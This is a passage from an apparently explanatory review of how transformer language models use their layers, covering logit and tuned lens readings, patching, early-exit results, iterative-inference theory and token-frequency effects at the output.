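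Curth and colleagues also used patching, changing one relation in a story and then restoring a single hidden state from the original version. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, the change has not yet spread to later words. In longer stories, restoring that state generally stopped working at an earlier layer. The models thus seem to use more layers on long chains partly by starting to combine information sooner, which can't be detected by measuring only when the answer appears.

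Curth and colleagues got clearer results by fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task in two ways. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, produced models whose accuracy rose in later layers for longer stories. It also ruined them as general language models, with perplexity on Wikipedia text above 1,000, compared with 15.6 for the original GPT-2 Large. LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights (here only in the attention blocks), kept GPT-2 Large's perplexity at 15.7. Under the logit lens, the LoRA models solved short and long stories at similar depths, although patching showed that they too used more layers to combine information in long ones. The strongest evidence that answers to harder questions emerge later therefore comes from models that full fine-tuning ruined for other uses. It shows that a transformer can learn to work this way, but ordinary pretrained models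 do so only weakly.

Whether a researcher sees the effect can also depend on the lens. *HyperLens* (Lu, Fan and Xu, 2026) tracked how much probability Qwen2.5-7B gave to its leading tokens at each layer. With the logit lens, the curves for easy and hard coding tasks were indistinguishable. They separated when each hidden state went through the model's last five layers before the unembedding. The area above the curve, which grows with the number of layers spent at low confidence, was 1.78 for the easy task and 3.05 for the hard one. However, researchers choose the number of extra layers, and Lu and colleagues note that too many would make every state look confident. The area is also larger when the model is still unsure at the last layer, so it doesn't distinguish late decisions from uncertain ones.

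### Agents over several turns

Some tasks become harder as they go on. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) studied models acting as agents, which use tools and react to the results over several turns. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. In the first turn of a coding task, skipping a layer in Qwen3-30B affected few later layers, mostly nearby ones. By the fourth turn, it affected many more, including distant ones. The same pattern appeared in research and table-processing tasks, and in a second model.

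Cui and Luo attribute this to growing complexity, but the text also gets longer with every turn. Their measure records the largest effect at any position, so a large effect is more likely in a longer text. If each position independently had a 1% chance of a large effect, a text of 100 tokens would contain at least one 63% of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens almost always would. They do not report results for a long but easy conversation, which would be the natural control. The Qwen3 models' predictions settled 92–94% of the way through the layers on all three kinds of agent task, by the same KL criterion that Hu and colleagues used. This is about as deep as the largest Qwen2.5 models settled on single questions.

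### Leaving early

If easy tokens settled early, a model could save computation by stopping at that layer, which is called early exit. Gupta and colleagues checked how often the prediction at an intermediate layer matched the final one, but they decoded the intermediate layers with the tuned lens, so any preference for common tokens that the lens adds would also affect these results. Patching remains their only test of depth use that doesn't depend on the lens.

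Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, used each model's own unembedding instead. They also gave the method an unrealistic advantage by letting it compare every layer's scores with the final scores and stop at the first layer whose scores were close enough. They then looked for the largest share of layers a model could skip while losing no more than about five percentage points of accuracy. The suitability score in the last column combines the layers saved with similarity to the final output, averaged over all possible exits.

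| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, grade-school mathematics | Suitability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues describe a decline across model generations. Scores fall from Llama2 to Llama3, but Qwen3 scores higher than Qwen2, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, scores highest. The savings are tiny for every model. Wei and colleagues also found that the pattern of similarity across layers depended mostly on the model and only weakly on the task, which is hard to reconcile with a model that adjusts its depth to each problem.

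These figures do not prove that the models need every layer. An intermediate state may contain the answer in coordinates that the final unembedding cannot decode. Wei and colleagues point out that extra training or added output heads can make early exit work better.

In the first version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues warned that early exit would interrupt the refining, causing more errors and too many frequent tokens. The accuracy results support the warning about errors. Whether early exit produces too many frequent tokens depends on how it decodes the state. An exit that works like the tuned lens probably would. A very early exit through the model's own unembedding should instead produce too many rare tokens, because the logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in early layers. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy but not which tokens the early exits produced, so their results don't test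 the warning about frequent tokens.

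## How does guess-then-refine fit other accounts of what layers do?

The idea that layers gradually improve a guess predates guess-then-refine and began with image classifiers. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) studies residual networks, in which every block adds its output to a running sum, as the blocks of a transformer do. The paper examines whether each block builds a new kind of representation or slightly improves an existing estimate, a process called iterative inference.

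Their argument starts from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let $\mathcal L(h)$ be the loss that results from sending a hidden state $h$ straight to the final classifier, and let $F_j(h_j)$ be what layer $j$ adds. If these additions are small, then

$$\mathcal L(h_L) \approx \mathcal L(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal L(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training therefore pushes each layer to move the state the opposite way, which makes the products negative. In a language model, the "classifier" is the final normalisation and the unembedding, so $\mathcal L(h_j)$ is the loss of the logit lens at layer $j$. Taken strictly, iterative inference predicts that the logit lens's guess improves at every layer.

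On a standard set of small images, Jastrzębski and colleagues found negative products for all blocks, with the most negative in the higher blocks. The higher blocks made small changes that often corrected the classification of images near the border between two classes. In two of the four networks, the first few blocks changed the state drastically, and removing them ruined accuracy. The formula is least reliable for such large changes, so the results support refinement in later layers much better than in early ones.

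Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia-6.9B. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. But the cosine similarity between the two, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and ±1 for parallel ones, never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, so at most 0.25% (0.05 squared) of an update's squared length lay along the gradient. The layers tend to lower the loss, but nearly all of each update has no first-order effect on it.

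### From smooth curves to token frequencies

Using the logit lens, nostalgebraist described a similar progression in language models, from nonsense to shallow guesses to better ones, and speculated that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space", converting its input into a prediction almost immediately. But according to an addendum to the post, input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands in later layers, which is high for a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the first *plasma* in the repeated sentence stayed unusually easy to find. The states evidently carried information about the input alongside any guess.

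Belrose and colleagues then found that the tuned lens's predictions converged smoothly on the final output. This is weak evidence that each layer holds a running estimate, because a trained lens would show smooth convergence whenever information about the output became gradually easier to decode. The average would also change smoothly if every prediction changed abruptly but at different layers.

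Predictions also do not always improve as they converge on the model's final output. When Belrose and colleagues put wrong examples in the prompt, the accuracy of one BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models peaked at an intermediate layer and fell to chance by the last.

These accounts include little about where the estimate starts. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by measuring how common the early predictions are and how many of them change. But their result fits the strict version of iterative inference poorly. If the early layers held an estimate based on token frequency in the last layer's coordinates, the logit lens should show common tokens in those layers, but it shows mostly rare ones. The early guess, if the model has one, must therefore be in other coordinates.

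### How a token reaches first place and stays there

The smooth curves also don't show how one token replaces another. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, took the MLP blocks apart to find out. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $\sum_i m_i v_i$, where the text determines the weights $m_i$. Adding one of these terms multiplies the probability of token $w$ by

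$$e^{\,m_i\, (u_w\cdot v_i)}$$

before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Here $u_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding, and the formula leaves out normalisation. Some vectors promoted recognisable groups of words. One in GPT-2 favoured *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea* and *soda*.

Geva and colleagues compared saturation, when the model's final choice reaches first place and keeps it until the last layer, with elimination, when the leading token loses first place. In GPT-2, the ten strongest terms in an update raised the saturating token's score by 1.3 on average, while their average effect on the eliminated token's score was only 0.1. Tokens thus mostly lost the lead because others overtook them. An early guess of *the* would therefore be replaced when layers promote a better candidate, even if no layer lowers the score of *the*. The exception was the last few layers, where some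 strong terms pushed the leading token down.

A small group of vectors, spread over all the layers, promoted common words such as *the*. They were mostly active when the input had at most three tokens or the next token was easy to infer. This supports Gupta and colleagues' view that common tokens are a fallback when context is missing. But here the text itself lacks the context, and the fallback is not confined to early layers.

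In a small sample of complete MLP outputs from GPT-2, with ten from each layer, about 34% of the tokens that the outputs promoted most belonged to groups of stopwords or punctuation. This makes it more plausible that the common tokens in the tuned lens's early readings come from its constant $b_\ell$.

The layer at which a prediction saturates also gives a measure of difficulty. Belrose and colleagues compared the saturation layer of Pythia 12B's top-1 prediction with how late in training the model had settled on its answer to the same question. Predictions tended to saturate in later layers on questions that took longer to learn. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they list, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

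In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what happens after saturation, the point at which the top-ranked token stops changing. They used the logit lens on GPT2-XL to record the layer at which each place in the ranking became fixed. In one example, *toy* settled in first place at layer 44, *ball* in second at layer 45 and *ribbon* in third at layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the top five places tended to settle in order. The researchers propose that the model works through separate tasks, choosing the first token before moving on to the second, and argue that such sharp transitions challenge iterative inference.

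Part of the order follows from the definition. When a token takes over first place, the token it replaces usually drops to second, so second place changes too and can't have settled any earlier. The order also appeared, down to the fourth place, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so it may come from the spacing of the scores rather than from training. In a long list of random scores, the gaps tend to be widest at the top, so small later updates reorder the lower places more easily.

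Lioubashevski and colleagues also transplanted hidden states between two positions that led to the same prediction but saturated at different layers. States from the saturation layer or later usually caused immediate saturation at the new position, while earlier states almost never did. They interpret this as a switch that makes the model move on. But if the predicted token already leads in the transplanted state, it would probably stay in the lead even without such a switch.

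Sharp changes in rank are compatible with gradual inference, because two tokens can swap ranks when their scores gradually cross. Ordered settling also concerns a later part of the process than guess-then-refine does. Most layer-1 guesses differ from the final prediction, so they have not saturated, and Gupta and colleagues mostly describe what happens before saturation.

### Do early layers guess, or do they read?

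Other accounts divide the layers by function and give the early layers little role in prediction. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They combined the results with other measurements, including some on Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed four stages.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
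|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention favours the previous five tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering | Build features such as sentiment or facts about a person | Features become easier to decode, but the logit lens barely approaches the final output |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the logit lens approaches the final output |
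| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. Their evidence that early layers make little progress towards a prediction comes from the logit lens, which may fail to decode those layers. The deletion results don't depend on a lens. Deleting a model's first layer made it spread its probability over very many tokens, whereas deleting a middle layer did little harm. If the first layer only supplied a rough guess for later layers to correct, deleting it should do less damage. Later layers apparently need the first layer to turn the input into a form they can use.

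Pythia's design helps explain why a layer-1 guess would be so crude. Its attention and MLP blocks run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP block receives only the current token. Attention brings in earlier tokens, but much of the layer-1 state can depend on the current token alone. This fits the possibility that the early guesses are based mostly on that token.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers by depth. The Jacobian lens gave noisy readings in roughly the first third of the layers, then showed concepts that were neither the input nor the next token, and in the final few layers showed the upcoming output. When the model had to count to five and introspect, the middle-layer readings included *halfway* and *done*, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues treat the middle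 layers as a workspace whose representations many later computations can use.

The lens itself may cause some of the early noise, because errors can build up as researchers pass gradients back through the later layers to fit it. A variant called the R-lens treats some nonlinear parts, such as the normalisation factor, as constants during that backward pass. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed *Japan* at the word *sushi* by layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. In most of the models tested, erasing the R-lens's direction for an intermediate concept like *Japan* also reduced accuracy more than erasing the Jacobian lens's direction. The improvement was largest in a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters and absent in the smallest models.

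These readings suggest that some early layers already identify what a word refers to, as the detokenization account would predict. They are compatible with the tuned lens's readings, because the word after *sushi* in the prompt is *originated*. A hidden state could contain *Japan* clearly and still give an affine map so little information about the next word that its best prediction is a very common token. A common top-1 prediction therefore doesn't show that guessing is the layer's main function.

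### What the second half adds

The accounts agree much better about later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the length of each layer's update with that of the hidden state it was added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. Updates in much of the first half tended to erase what was in the state, and those in the second half strengthened it.

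They also skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on the updates of all later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction but had little effect on later layers' updates. In another test, they skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The first half therefore prepares information that later positions use, and a lens aimed at the next token can easily miss it.

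From around the middle layers, the logit lens's distribution also began to approach the model's final distribution, and its top five tokens increasingly matched the model's. This is good evidence for the "refine" half of guess-then-refine, but it doesn't test the "guess" half because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether extra depth brings new kinds of computation by training linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, and the researchers conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. The conference version of the paper reports its findings for Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2.

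The matching layers show that the two models work in a similar order, but the larger model may still perform computation that the smaller one doesn't, since even the best available map can miss it. The transformer design may not be the cause of the limit. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, the models did use more layers for the later steps of a calculation.

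Csordás and colleagues' strongest claim conflicts with the workspace account. They found no evidence that models combine intermediate results across layers, since questions with more steps did not shift the work to later layers. Gurnee and colleagues' *Mars* example is evidence that models do combine them. Both observations could hold if models combine results within a fixed range of layers. Curth and colleagues' patching experiments suggest another possibility, since some models handled longer chains by starting to combine information sooner. Checking only for a shift to later layers would miss both possibilities.

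### Token frequency at the output

Guess-then-refine gives token frequency its main role at the start, but frequency also matters at the end. Suppose the final state contains a direction $d$ that raises each token's score by the logarithm of its frequency $f(v)$, so that $W_U d = \log f$. Adding $\alpha d$ to the state, just before the unembedding, changes the output probabilities from $p(v)$ to

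$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,f(v)^\alpha.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pulls the output towards common tokens, and a negative one pushes it away from them. For example, suppose *the* is 1,000 times as common as *Paris*, and the context makes *Paris* 20 times as probable as *the*. With $\alpha = 0.5$, *the* gains a factor of about 32 relative to *Paris* and becomes about 1.6 times as probable as *Paris*.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons that work through such a direction. Switching them off changed the model's loss, but less so when the researchers blocked the frequency direction. The less confident a model was, the closer its final output tended to be to the token frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) similarly argues that models encode a preference based on token frequency and adjust its strength. It looks for this preference in the last layer's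 state.

The experiments on these neurons provide causal evidence, which Gupta and colleagues' frequency buckets do not, because the researchers changed the model and measured its final output. The results also suggest that a model can favor common tokens when it is uncertain, even at the end of its computation. It may do the same in its early layers, but the causal evidence so far concerns the output.
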